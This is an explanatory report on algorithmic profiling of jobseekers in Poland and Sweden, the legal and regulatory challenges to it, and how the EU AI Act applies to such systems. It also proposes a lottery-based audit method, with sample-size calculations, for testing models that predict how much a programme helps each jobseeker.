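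A caseworker interviewed each jobseeker and filled in the questionnaire on a computer. It covered the person's distance from the labour market and their readiness to enter or return to it. According to Berman's *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (2024), there were 24 questions, and each answer scored from 0 for the most employable to 8 for the least. The answers came from fixed lists, although the interview could feel like an open conversation. For example, a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to Niklas's article on the Polish system.

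The designers of the Polish score did not derive its points from what had happened to past clients, so it was neither a risk model nor an effect model. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance instead of to the results of analysis. The formula would count the difference between scoring 8 and scoring 2 on a question even if both groups found work equally often, whereas a risk model trained on past records would give that difference no weight. The same study found that the data about jobseekers were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, which infers a hidden trait from a set of answers.

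The result was one of three profiles, and the 2014 act specified what each could receive. The shares are those Niklas reports.

| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Support available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, with counselling and some other help only in justified cases |
| II | 65% | Nearly all programmes, including training and subsidised work |
| III | 33% | A programme of activation and social integration, special programmes, outsourced activation and supported work, with counselling only in justified cases |

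A third of jobseekers therefore had no access to ordinary training courses. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many unemployed people from programmes and blurred the criteria for entry. The restrictions on profile III resembled AMS's plan for group C and relied on the same assumption about who benefits from programmes, which the questionnaire could not test.

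### Why caseworkers accepted the profile

Caseworkers formally made the final decision. But they accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases, according to official statistics reported in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

Earlier research mostly explained such deference by the limits of human thinking, such as a tendency to trust a computer too much. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, argue that caseworkers' circumstances matter too. They identify four kinds of factors that influenced how caseworkers supervised the Polish algorithm: the policy, the organisation of the job centre, caseworkers' professional role and the technology. If they are right, training caseworkers to be more sceptical would not be enough, because a sceptical caseworker can still have good reasons to leave a wrong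 profile unchanged.

The 99.4% figure may also overstate how often caseworkers agreed with the algorithm. Caseworkers entered the answers themselves, so one who wanted a different profile could sometimes get it by choosing different answers, which would appear in the statistics as acceptance. Choosing answers this way would also make the data less reliable, though guarded answers from jobseekers could have had the same effect.

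Jobseekers had much less influence. In theory, profiling required their consent, but those who refused lost their status as unemployed and, with it, access to public healthcare. Scott and colleagues report that jobseekers had no right to question or appeal against their profile, and that the authorities saw public knowledge of how the system worked as an obstacle to running it efficiently. The authorities also kept the scoring criteria secret. This made it harder for people to tailor their answers, but it also prevented them from noticing when a wrong answer had kept them off a course.

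### The Constitutional Tribunal's ruling

The ombudsman asked the Constitutional Tribunal to examine two provisions of the amended act and part of the minister's regulation. The ombudsman complained that the act gave jobseekers no adequate way to challenge the profile assigned to them (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018). The ombudsman also argued that Article 34a(3c), by leaving the rules on profiling to the minister, breached the constitutional protection of private life and personal data, as well as the limits on what a minister may regulate.

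On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal, sitting in private with five judges, held Article 34a(3c) unconstitutional, according to the Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018). The constitution requires an act of parliament to determine what personal data the state may collect about people, but parliament had left this to a ministerial regulation.

The ruling therefore rested on who had made the rules, not on whether the score was accurate or the profiles fair. Parliament could in principle have met the objection by writing the same 24 questions into the act. In a separate, unanimous notice to parliament and the minister, the Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) addressed gaps in the procedure for setting a profile and stated that closing them was necessary for a coherent legal system.

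The government chose instead to abolish profiling, which ended in 2019. In its reasons for the bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, it cites the ruling on Article 34a(3c) as the cause of the change. GISWatch, a civil-society publication on digital rights, calls this a successful human rights intervention. It did end the system, but it set no precedent on how accurate such a score must be.

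### How the Swedish assessment works

In 2019, four Swedish parties agreed to reform the employment service so that independent providers would help jobseekers into work. The programme Rusta och matcha ("prepare and match") began in 2020 and covered the whole country from 2021. Participants choose a provider, which gives them guidance or training. *Rusta och matcha* (2024), a report by IFAU, the Swedish institute that evaluates labour market policy, notes that independent providers now run much of the country's labour market policy in practice.

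Berman describes the first version of the tool, which the service used until it revised the programme in April 2023. It was a neural-network risk model trained on 1.1 million snapshots of jobseekers over ten years. The inputs were 26 kinds of personal information, including age, gender, education and past unemployment, along with the levels of unemployment, income, education and citizenship in the person's postal area. The network estimated the probability of each of 14 possible employment statuses. The service added two of these probabilities to get the chance that the person would have a permanent, temporary or part-time job within six months.

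A separate rule then combined this chance with the number of days the person had already been unemployed, and classed them as too near the job market for the programme, suitable, or too far away. The service set the limits between these groups partly according to its budget and the number of participants it wanted, and adjusted them from time to time. If it lowered the minimum job chance from 15% to 10%, for example, someone with a 12% chance would be admitted instead of refused, though nothing about them had changed.

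The service set the limits to reach the people most likely to find a job through the programme. But the network estimated only each jobseeker's chances of finding work, not how much the programme would improve them. So the service had to assume that people with middling chances would benefit most, as AMS did for group B.

Caseworkers had instructions to follow the recommendation in most cases. To overrule a refusal, they had to contact a special working group, and some told researchers they were reluctant to do so because the group rarely made exceptions. They had more freedom with an earlier Swedish tool, when their instructions were to consider its recommendation carefully but also use their professional judgement.

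The current version differs somewhat. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* lists 16 kinds of data, including country of birth, gender, age, disability, municipality, education and membership of an unemployment insurance fund. A person whom the tool would once have labelled too far away is now "assessed as needing in-depth support", and the service promises to investigate that need further. For people it finds suitable, the tool also recommends how much support the provider should give. The notice describes the result as one part of a caseworker's wider assessment, but does not explain how much weight caseworkers give the result or how they can depart from it.

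### Letters that named factors but no facts

Under the first version, the service sent each participant a letter with reasons for the decision, but people it turned down got written reasons only if they asked. A typical letter said that the service had compared the person's information with statistics to assess how close they were to the job market, then listed four factors, such as length of unemployment and city of residence. The system wrote the reasons from a template, and caseworkers signed the letters but had instructions not to change the reasons.

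Berman found that the list could mislead people. The template always put length of unemployment first, even for people who had been unemployed so long that other factors mattered more. The system chose the other factors using LIME, a method for explaining models too complex to read directly. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record, runs them through the model and fits a simpler model to the results. The simpler model may not match the original, and LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction.

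Even a correct list from LIME would explain the estimated chance of finding work, not the decision. Berman describes a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a 40% chance of finding work. The rule excludes this person from support as too near the job market because they have been unemployed for so short a time. Age has lowered their chance of finding work, which is a reason to give support, yet the letter could list age as a reason for refusing it.

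Berman contrasts this with a letter from Sweden's social insurance agency about a reduced disability benefit. The agency wrote that the person had worked 24 hours a week since January, which was more than half-time, and that half compensation requires working capacity to have fallen by at least half. The recipient can dispute the hours, or argue that they give a false picture of how much work the person can manage, but a jobseeker told only that "city of residence" contributed to a decision has nothing to correct. The jobseekers' letters also left out the limits, so recipients could not tell how narrowly they had missed a place.

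### Accuracy and simpler models

Berman also reports tests in which the Swedish service compared its neural network with two models that are easier to explain.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple linear model | 66% |
| Neural network in use | 68% |
| Small decision tree combined with six linear models | 74% |

The service therefore gained little or nothing from a model that its staff called a black box. These tests covered the first version, so they do not show how accurate the current one is.

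The percentages are also less impressive than they look. All three models had to admit the same number of people. Without that restriction, admitting everyone would have been more accurate on the same measure than using any of the models.

Denmark's employment service has used a risk model simple enough to print as a flowchart, a decision tree with five variables. If a jobseeker is not confident of finding work, the model predicts an 83% risk of unemployment whatever the other answers. For more optimistic people, it also considers age, previous employment and migration status. A jobseeker can follow the questions and see which answer would have led to a different result. Using migration status raises the same fairness concerns as it does elsewhere, but jobseekers can at least see that the model uses it.

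### The Swedish privacy authority's review

IMY, the Swedish authority for privacy protection, announced its review in early November 2026, after tips from the public and media reports. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), an article in a trade union magazine, lists five questions:

- whether the system is lawful
- whether it is necessary
- how it works
- whether it makes automated decisions
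- whether jobseekers have learned how the service uses their data

*Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* (Wallenrud, 2026) reports that the second question includes whether the service collects more data than it needs. *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026) quotes IMY's press release, in which the unit head Linn Sandmark said that people need to understand how AI uses their data in cases that greatly affect their lives, such as starting work or studying.

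The newspaper Aftonbladet alleged that the tool is inaccurate and discriminates, that jobseekers do not find out it has profiled them, that caseworkers do not know how it works, and that lawyers at the service had resigned in protest. Berman's findings support some of these allegations for the first version, particularly the complaint that caseworkers could not understand its results. The allegation that jobseekers do not find out is harder to assess, because the service describes the profiling on its website, but people reading that description would not learn whether the tool had assessed them.

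IMY planned to begin with a full-day inspection on 24 November, where six of its staff would watch the employment service demonstrate the tool. It would then interview caseworkers by video over the following weeks. IMY could learn from these interviews how often caseworkers depart from the tool's recommendation and whether they feel free to do so, which the Austrian courts never established for AMAS. None of the three articles reports a response from the employment service. The review was still under way in November, and IMY can demand changes if it finds breaches.

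### Scores that select people for checks

Employment services can also use profiling to control jobseekers. In 2026, France Travail tested a score that selects jobseekers for checks. People with high scores face scrutiny and possibly a sanction instead of getting help, so the harm falls mostly on those wrongly selected. The results of the checks can also seem to confirm the score. If inspectors mainly check people with high scores, they will find most breaches among them, and a model retrained on those results will select similar people again. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a model that flagged people for benefit fraud investigations, after IMY intervened and media reports said the model was discriminatory.

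### Notice, reasons and appeal

The two countries' jobseekers faced different obstacles when they wanted to understand or challenge a result.

| | Poland, 2014–2019 | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act and a ministerial regulation, with a key provision later struck down | "Public interests" and "exercise of official authority" under data protection law, now under review |
| Notice | Jobseekers sat the interview, but the scoring was secret | A web page lists the data and possible results |
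| Reasons | No account of how the answers produced the profile | In the first version, up to four factors without their values, and for refusals only on request |
| Route to challenge | No appeal against the profile | A general right to appeal against decisions with significant effects, but vague reasons to argue against |

Sweden did better than Poland on notice and appeal, but the weak reasons it gave for decisions undermined both. Swedish law allows a person to appeal against a decision that affects their situation "in a not insignificant way". To use that right, a jobseeker must identify a mistake, and the letters gave them little information to help them find one. The Polish questionnaire would have been much easier to explain. A job centre could have told people which answers had lost them the most points, as Berman notes, if the authorities had disclosed the scoring.

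Human involvement did not make up for these gaps. *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* (Kuba and Staszewska, 2022) explains that, even before Article 22 of the GDPR, Polish data protection law prohibited final decisions based solely on computer processing, with exceptions for contracts and for laws that protected the person's interests. A decision could fall outside this ban if a caseworker formally had the final say, even if the caseworker changed only six results in a thousand.

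Scott and colleagues held a workshop with 13 unemployed migrants in Germany, who accepted profiling if it helped a service give better guidance but not if it denied people support. The group is too small to represent jobseekers in general, but its view suggests that people might tolerate a score used to start a conversation about their needs and resent the same score used to refuse them a course.

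### Which failures an effect model would share

An effect model could test the assumption behind both systems, that people with the weakest prospects gain too little from ordinary programmes. It would not fix secret criteria, uncorrected errors in the data, an inadequate legal basis or the problem of caseworkers who feel unable to disagree. A service could also move the cut-off for a predicted effect to suit its budget without telling anyone, as the Swedish service did with its limits.

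Decisions based on how much a course would help each person would be harder to explain. Suppose a 35-year-old has a 50% chance of finding work without a course and 60% with it, while a 55-year-old has a 20% chance without it and 30% with it. The course adds 10 points for both, so age doesn't affect the gain even though it greatly affects their prospects. A letter to the 55-year-old that left out age would be correct, but the recipient would probably think the service had ignored their biggest problem.

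A more useful letter might state that people with similar records worked about one month more over two years if they took the course, and that the 200 places went to people with a predicted gain of at least two months. The recipient could check the record and would know how far below the cutoff they were. If the service used a policy tree, they could also see which answer decided the outcome.

But they could not show that the one-month estimate was wrong for them. If a risk model predicts that someone is unlikely to find work, that person can later point out that they found a job. If someone misses a course and stays unemployed, the service can reply that the course would not have helped, and nobody can observe whether it would have. To appeal against a predicted effect, a jobseeker would therefore have to challenge the evidence for a whole group, which requires the service's data and an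 expert to analyse them.

Like a strict allocation rule, strict profiling also removes the comparison an effect model needs, between similar people who did and did not get support. Because profile III closed ordinary courses to a third of Polish jobseekers, later records included few or no people in that group who had taken one. In Sweden, by contrast, the limits changed, so similar people fell on different sides of them at different dates. Analysts could compare these people to estimate the programme's effect near each limit, provided they allowed for changes in the labour market between those dates.

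## The European Union: legal duties and how to audit an effect model

From December 2027, a European employment service that uses a model to decide who gets support will probably have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules cover documentation, human oversight and explanations, but do not specify how to test whether a predicted effect is accurate. The most reliable test is to assign support by lottery in a small share of cases and compare the results.

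### Is such a model high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. These uses are legal, but the organisations responsible for them have extra duties. No entry mentions the allocation of employment support, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on how lawyers interpret three broader entries.

| Entry in Annex III | What it covers | When it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| 5(a), public services | Judging eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing or withdrawing them | The model helps decide who gets counselling or a course |
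| 4(a), employment | Recruiting or selecting people for work | The model helps decide whom a service refers to an employer |
| 3(a), education | Deciding who enters educational and vocational training institutions, or assigning people to them | The model helps decide who goes to a vocational school |

The entry on public services fits best. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes "employment and training services" among essential services. The Act's recital refers more vaguely to social services that protect people who lose their jobs.

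The draft treats a system that divides limited home-care hours among people who are all eligible as high-risk, but it excludes systems that use anonymised data to match people with the public support that best fits their needs. An effect model that ranks clients for scarce places is much closer to the home-care example, since people near the bottom of the ranking lose places to people near the top. The exclusion still gives a service some basis for arguing that every registered jobseeker is eligible for support and that its model only suggests which programme suits each person.

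The draft places systems that rank candidates for vacancies under the employment entry, even if a caseworker makes the referral. A model that assigns subsidised jobs could fall under both entries, but sending someone on a CV course is not recruitment. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The draft is not legally binding, and courts could interpret the entries differently.

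The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Risk models and effect models both profile people, because they use personal data to evaluate someone's prospects.

Leaving the final decision to a caseworker doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category either, because the European Commission considers only what a system is for when classifying it. The caseworker's role does matter under Article 22 of the GDPR, and AMS won its case in Austria because caseworkers had real authority over the result. AMAS could therefore have complied with that article and still been high-risk under the AI Act.

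The Act may not cover scores that officials write themselves. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recital 12 excludes those that only carry out rules defined by people. The designers of Poland's questionnaire chose the points themselves, so it might not count as AI, even though it made a third of unemployed people ineligible for ordinary courses. A policy tree looks just as simple, but a program derives the tree's questions from data, so it probably does count.

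### Duties on the provider and the public body

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An employment service that builds its own model is both. The table lists the main duties in the 2024 text.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
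| Data quality (Article 10) | Provider | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, state assumptions, and look for biases and gaps |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Both | Record the system's operation automatically and keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Both | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and give the job to trained staff with the authority to do so |
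| Accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public body | Before first use, describe who could suffer what harm, who will oversee the system and how people can complain |
| Registration (Article 49) | Both | Enter the system and its use in an EU database |
| Notice and explanation (Articles 26 and 86) | Public body | Tell people that it uses the system on them and, if they ask, explain the system's role in an adverse decision and the decision's main elements |

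A service could fulfil all these duties and still use a wrong effect model. Its data could be representative of all jobseekers and still be confounded, because representativeness concerns who is in the records, not why some of them attended a programme. The duty to state assumptions is more useful, because a provider that takes it seriously would have to write down that its estimates assume no unrecorded confounding, and an auditor could then ask for evidence of that.

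The six-month minimum period for keeping logs is too short for an audit. A service that deletes its scores at that point cannot compare them with jobseekers' employment a year later.

The Act also does not say how to measure the accuracy of a predicted effect. Technical standards may eventually do so, and a system that conforms to the official ones is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

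For uses like these, the 2024 text doesn't require an outside body to check the provider's compliance, so an employment service that builds its own model would check its own compliance.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. It cites delays in preparing standards and in setting up national supervision.

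If a public authority's system is in use before that date, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly in the meantime. VDAB may therefore have more than three years to make its risk model comply. Finland plans to introduce its AI-based assessment of jobseekers in 2027, and launching in November instead of December could give it an extra two years and eight months. Replacing a risk model with an effect model would almost certainly count as a new system or a significant change, but it is less clear whether retraining the same model on newer records would.

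The amendment to the Act did not postpone the right to an explanation, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet. A jobseeker who relied on the right today would have an uncertain case. Data protection law already applies, as the review of the Swedish tool illustrates.

The amendment also makes some audits easier. Data on ethnic origin, health and disability have special legal protection, while data on gender and nationality do not. The 2024 text allowed only providers to use the specially protected data to detect and correct bias. Now deployers may do so too, in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. A service that bought its model from a company could therefore check for itself whether the model fails disabled jobseekers.

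### Proposals written for employment services

HECAT, an EU-funded research project on algorithms in employment services, proposed a reporting standard in *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023). The standard would require services to document their data sources, the weight of each variable, possible biases and any capacity limits built into the model. Services would also state which accuracy measure they use, report false positives and false negatives, and compare predictions with actual outcomes. They would arrange internal and external audits and set up a complaints procedure. HECAT criticises many published accuracy figures for not showing how often a model fails to identify people at high risk.

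This standard would have exposed several of the problems with AMAS, but it is meant for risk models. A risk model's false positives are people labelled high-risk who soon find work, and a service can count them. For an effect model, a false positive would be someone who was predicted to benefit from a programme and did not, and nobody can identify that person. The standard also doesn't cover how past clients came to attend programmes, or whether the records include similar people who did not attend.

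In *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*, a discussion paper from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025) propose building ethics into AI development from the start. Their prototype recommends vacancies. It predicts how likely a jobseeker is to be hired for a job, how long the job would last and what it would pay, so it is neither a risk model nor an effect model.

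An ethicist works in the development team, and the researchers interviewed caseworkers about their needs. The caseworkers were open to the recommendations but wanted to know where they came from. The team also plans to check results for combinations of characteristics, such as women over 50 of a particular nationality, because separate checks on women and older people can both miss a problem that affects only older women. The team wants training and feedback to continue after launch, with permanent contact points.

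These steps could make a model fairer and easier to use, but they would not show whether following it helps anyone. The prototype might correctly predict that someone will get a job they would have found anyway.

The paper's account of Sweden also shows why good intentions need to be checked against what a tool does. Bauer and colleagues praise the Swedish service for directing extra help to people at the highest risk. That may have been true of an earlier tool, but the first version of the Rusta och matcha tool excluded people it classed as too far from the job market.

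The OECD gives more general advice, which a service could follow without measuring any effects. *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* reports that the OECD's 2022 brief on digital employment services calls for active monitoring and evaluation and for attention to people with weak digital skills. Bauer and colleagues note that an earlier OECD report stresses involving caseworkers and jobseekers in design, testing and evaluation.

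### Why an ordinary accuracy check fails

An analyst can check a risk model by waiting and counting how many people found work, but a worthless effect model can score perfectly on the same check.

Suppose caseworkers send their more motivated clients on a course that has no effect on anyone's chance of finding work, and the records do not include motivation. Of those who attend, 60% find work, compared with 50% of those who do not. An effect model trained on these records predicts a 60% chance of a job with the course and 50% without it, an effect of 10 percentage points. The real effect is zero, because the clients who attended would have had a 60% chance anyway. Yet both predictions will match the outcomes every year as long as caseworkers keep choosing clients in the same way.

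Checking more cases would not reveal this. An auditor can, however, check the average effect among people with similar predictions, as long as they were randomly assigned to get the programme or not.

### The audit, step by step

The auditor begins by writing down which outcome to measure and when, which groups to compare, and what result would count as a failure. Otherwise, someone could later pick the comparison that makes the model look best.

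The service then creates a random holdout. For example, it could take 5% of new clients who qualify for a programme, score them as usual, store the scores and draw lots to decide who gets an offer. The ordinary allocation rule decides the other 95% of cases. The holdout must include people whom the rule would refuse, or auditors could not tell whether the rule refuses the wrong people. Caseworkers should not see the holdout clients' scores, because in Fribourg the forecasts themselves changed how much attention people got.

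Once the results are available, the auditor sorts everyone in the holdout into bands by predicted effect and, within each band, compares people who got an offer with people who did not. In this invented example, each band contains 1,600 people with an offer and 1,600 without.

| Band | Average predicted effect | In work, with an offer | In work, without an offer | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
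| Highest third | 9 points | 58% | 51% | 7 points |
| Middle third | 5 points | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Lowest third | 1 point | 49% | 46% | 3 points |

The model ranks the bands correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. It predicts that giving 1,000 places to the highest band would add 90 jobs. The measured figure is 70, and assigning the same places by lottery would add 50.

Even this result is uncertain. Each measured effect has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the programme clearly helps the highest band but may do nothing for the lowest. The four-point gap between those bands has a margin of about five points, so the audit has not yet shown that the ranking is better than chance.

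The auditor can use the same holdout to test whether the effect model allocates places better than the simpler method it is meant to replace, by also ranking the same people by risk score or by how long they have been unemployed.

In practice, people may have different chances in the lottery, as claimants in Rhode Island did from week to week. The auditor then has to give more weight to people whose result in the draw was unlikely:

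effect in a band = (1/n) × Σ [D × Y/e − (1 − D) × Y/(1 − e)].

Here n is the number of people in the band, D is 1 for those who got an offer and 0 otherwise, Y is 1 for those in work and e is each person's chance of an offer. Suppose a band has 200 people, each with a 50% chance. If 55 of the 100 people with an offer find work, and 50 of the 100 without one do, the formula gives (110 − 100)/200, or 5 percentage points. Because the formula uses e, the service must record each person's chance at the time of the draw.

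The auditor next repeats the comparison for each demographic group. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 5 points for a band with equal numbers of women and men, but women gain 8 and men gain 2. The average is exactly right, so the overall check finds no error. But the rule treats women and men in the band as if they gain equally, so it may give men places that would have helped women more. This check tests only whether predictions are equally correct for each group, so the auditor must check equal access and equal outcomes separately.

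Finally, the service keeps the holdout running and the auditor repeats the analysis, because labour markets and programmes change. If the outcome is employment after 12 months, the auditor cannot assess everyone who entered in 2028 until the end of 2029. Outcomes measured sooner can mislead because of the lock-in effect.

Displacement needs a separate test that varies the number of places between areas.

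### How many people an audit needs

To compare two shares, p₁ without an offer and p₂ with one, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 means that a useless programme would produce a difference this convincing only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. For a rise in employment from 50% to 55%,

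n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

That is about 3,120 people across the two arms combined. The Fribourg trial, with 3,183 jobseekers, was barely large enough for one such test. To test groups separately, an auditor needs that many people in each group.

| Question | People needed |
|---|---|
| Does the programme raise employment by 5 points overall? | 3,120 |
| Does it do so for women, and for men? | 6,250 |
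| Does it do so in each of four groups? | 12,500 |
| Does it do so in each of three bands within each of four groups? | 37,500 |
| Is the effect 5 points larger in one band than in another? | 12,500 |

The last question matters most for an effect model because it concerns the ranking. Answering it requires four times as many people as answering the first, because it involves comparing two uncertain differences.

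Low take-up further increases the sample size needed. At Rhode Island's take-up of about 69%, a programme that adds 5 points for people who attend would add only about 3.5 points across everyone offered it. The auditor would then need about 3,300 people in each arm instead of 1,560.

A large service could run the simpler tests. If 100,000 people register each year and 5% enter the lottery, the holdout will have 5,000 people a year, enough for one overall test. But a minority that makes up 10% of clients contributes only 500 people a year, so a separate test for that group would take more than six years. By then, the programme and the labour market may have changed.

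The service could enter a quarter of that minority in the lottery instead of 5%, which would cut the wait to about 15 months. People in the minority would then be five times as likely as other clients to have their support decided by chance, which might itself look like unequal treatment. The auditor could also test only for a large effect, such as a 10-point rise. This would need about 770 people, or a year and a half of data, but could easily miss a smaller effect.

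Small programmes are even harder to audit. Only 1,305 people in the Flemish study took short vocational training, fewer than one trial arm requires. Regions that run the same course could pool their results, or the service could accept that it cannot rank people by that programme's predicted effect with any confidence.

### Is it fair to draw lots?

A lottery can deny a place to someone who needs it in order to produce a statistic. This is easier to defend when there are too few places, because somebody will miss out however the service chooses. The lottery doesn't reduce the number of places, and it gives a chance to people who would never get one under the allocation rule.

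A critic can object that the service has a model, and if the model is any good, the lottery gives some places to people who will gain less. This is a real drawback. In the example with three bands, a place adds 0.07 jobs if it goes to the highest band and 0.05 if it goes to someone chosen at random. If the service gives out 2,500 places a year by lottery instead of giving them to the highest band, about 50 fewer people will find work each year.

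But the service knows that figure only because it ran the lottery. Without one, it would have believed the model's predictions, including any that were wrong for women or out of date. The lottery puts just as many people in work if the ranking turns out to be no better than chance, and more if the ranking is worse than chance. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest when a model is new or the labour market has just changed. As evidence accumulates, the case weakens and the service could shrink the holdout, though not to zero.

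Some people should be left out of the draw, such as those who urgently need support or, like Rhode Island's veterans, have a legal right to it. The audit provides no evidence about the people left out, so a service that excludes everyone its staff worry about will not learn whether the model works for them.

Being selected can also be unwelcome if people who refuse a course lose benefits. The service could promise not to sanction anyone in the holdout, but the audit would then measure the effect of a voluntary offer, while other clients face a compulsory one. Offering a place later to everyone who loses the draw is fairer to them, but the comparison ends when those offers are made. With a 12-month wait, the audit could still measure effects at one year, but not over the longer term.

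Jobseekers should know that the lottery exists and how to complain about it. Requiring consent is more difficult, because those who agree to a lottery may differ from those who refuse. The AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before launch, but the 2024 text requires informed consent and limits tests to six months, extendable once by another six. Even a year is short for programmes whose benefits appear only after the lock-in effect has passed, which is another reason to keep a holdout after launch.

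### Who should do what

The AI Act assigns some audit tasks to regulators and public bodies, but it does not require the holdout or an independent analysis of it. The work could be divided as follows.

| Who | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Employment service | Assess the effect on rights, run the lottery, keep the scores and logs, and pay for the audit |
| Outside auditor | Fix the plan in advance, check the draw, analyse the original records and publish the results |
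| Regulators | Demand documents, inspect the system, and order the service to correct or stop it |
| Courts | Decide whether the system has a legal basis and whether individual decisions were lawful |
| Jobseekers' representatives | Help choose the outcomes and exclusions, collect complaints and support people who appeal |

The auditor, not the service, should analyse the holdout, because the service's managers have an interest in the result and analysts' choices can change the figures, as they did in the Flemish study. The auditor needs the right to publish without the service's approval. Ministers or parliament should set the weights for different groups, rather than the service or the auditor.

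The European Union's amendment makes it clearer how equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can get evidence. They can request documents created under the Act from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The authority must obtain the documents from the provider or the service if necessary. Equality bodies can request only documents that exist because of the Act, so a service should include the holdout results in its official risk management file to make them available.

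Courts also need better evidence than they had in Austria. The employment service can produce it by hiding the model's recommendation in some randomly chosen cases, and jobseekers' representatives can use it too.

### When to suspend the model

Under the 2024 text, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act leaves open what that means for employment support. A service could avoid arguing about it in a crisis by agreeing on triggers beforehand, for example:

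- the programme appears to harm a group that the model sends to it
- people with high predicted effects gain no more than people with low ones in two successive audits
- many new clients are unlike anyone in the training data
- scores or lottery records are missing
- checks on individual cases find too many wrong decisions

The last trigger has a precedent in Sweden. *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* reports that in 2018 the employment service retired an automated system that checked whether benefit recipients met their obligations, after an internal report found that 10–15% of the system's decisions needed revising.

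For the first trigger, the service must decide how much evidence of harm to require. With 1,560 people in each arm, a measured loss would have to exceed 3.5 points to meet the usual 5% standard. A measured loss of 3 points would not meet it, even though real harm would be more likely than bad luck if nobody had strong reasons to expect a benefit. The service could set the limit at 2.3 points and accept a 10% risk of suspending a programme assignment that does neither good nor harm. A false alarm does less damage if a decent alternative, such as a simple published rule or a lottery, is ready to keep the places full while analysts investigate.

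The second trigger needs a different standard. Two audits in a row could easily find no difference just because their samples were small. Before suspending a model on this ground, the service should check that the audits were large enough to detect the difference the model predicts.

### What to publish

HECAT's list is a good start, but for an effect model the service should also publish the outcome it measures, the measurement date, the number of places, the cut-offs and any weights for particular groups. The most important addition is a table like the one above, with predicted and measured effects in each band, separate results for each group and their margins of error. The table should also state which groups were too small to test, because readers may otherwise assume that the model has no problems in those groups.

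Results for very small groups could identify individuals, so the auditor may have to combine those groups. If the model relies on a questionnaire, publishing the cut-off could tempt jobseekers to tailor their answers, as Polish officials feared. Secrecy is less justified when the inputs come from official employment records, which jobseekers cannot easily change. The service should keep a dated record of every change to the model, the cut-offs and the programmes, so that someone refused a place can find out which rule applied at the time.
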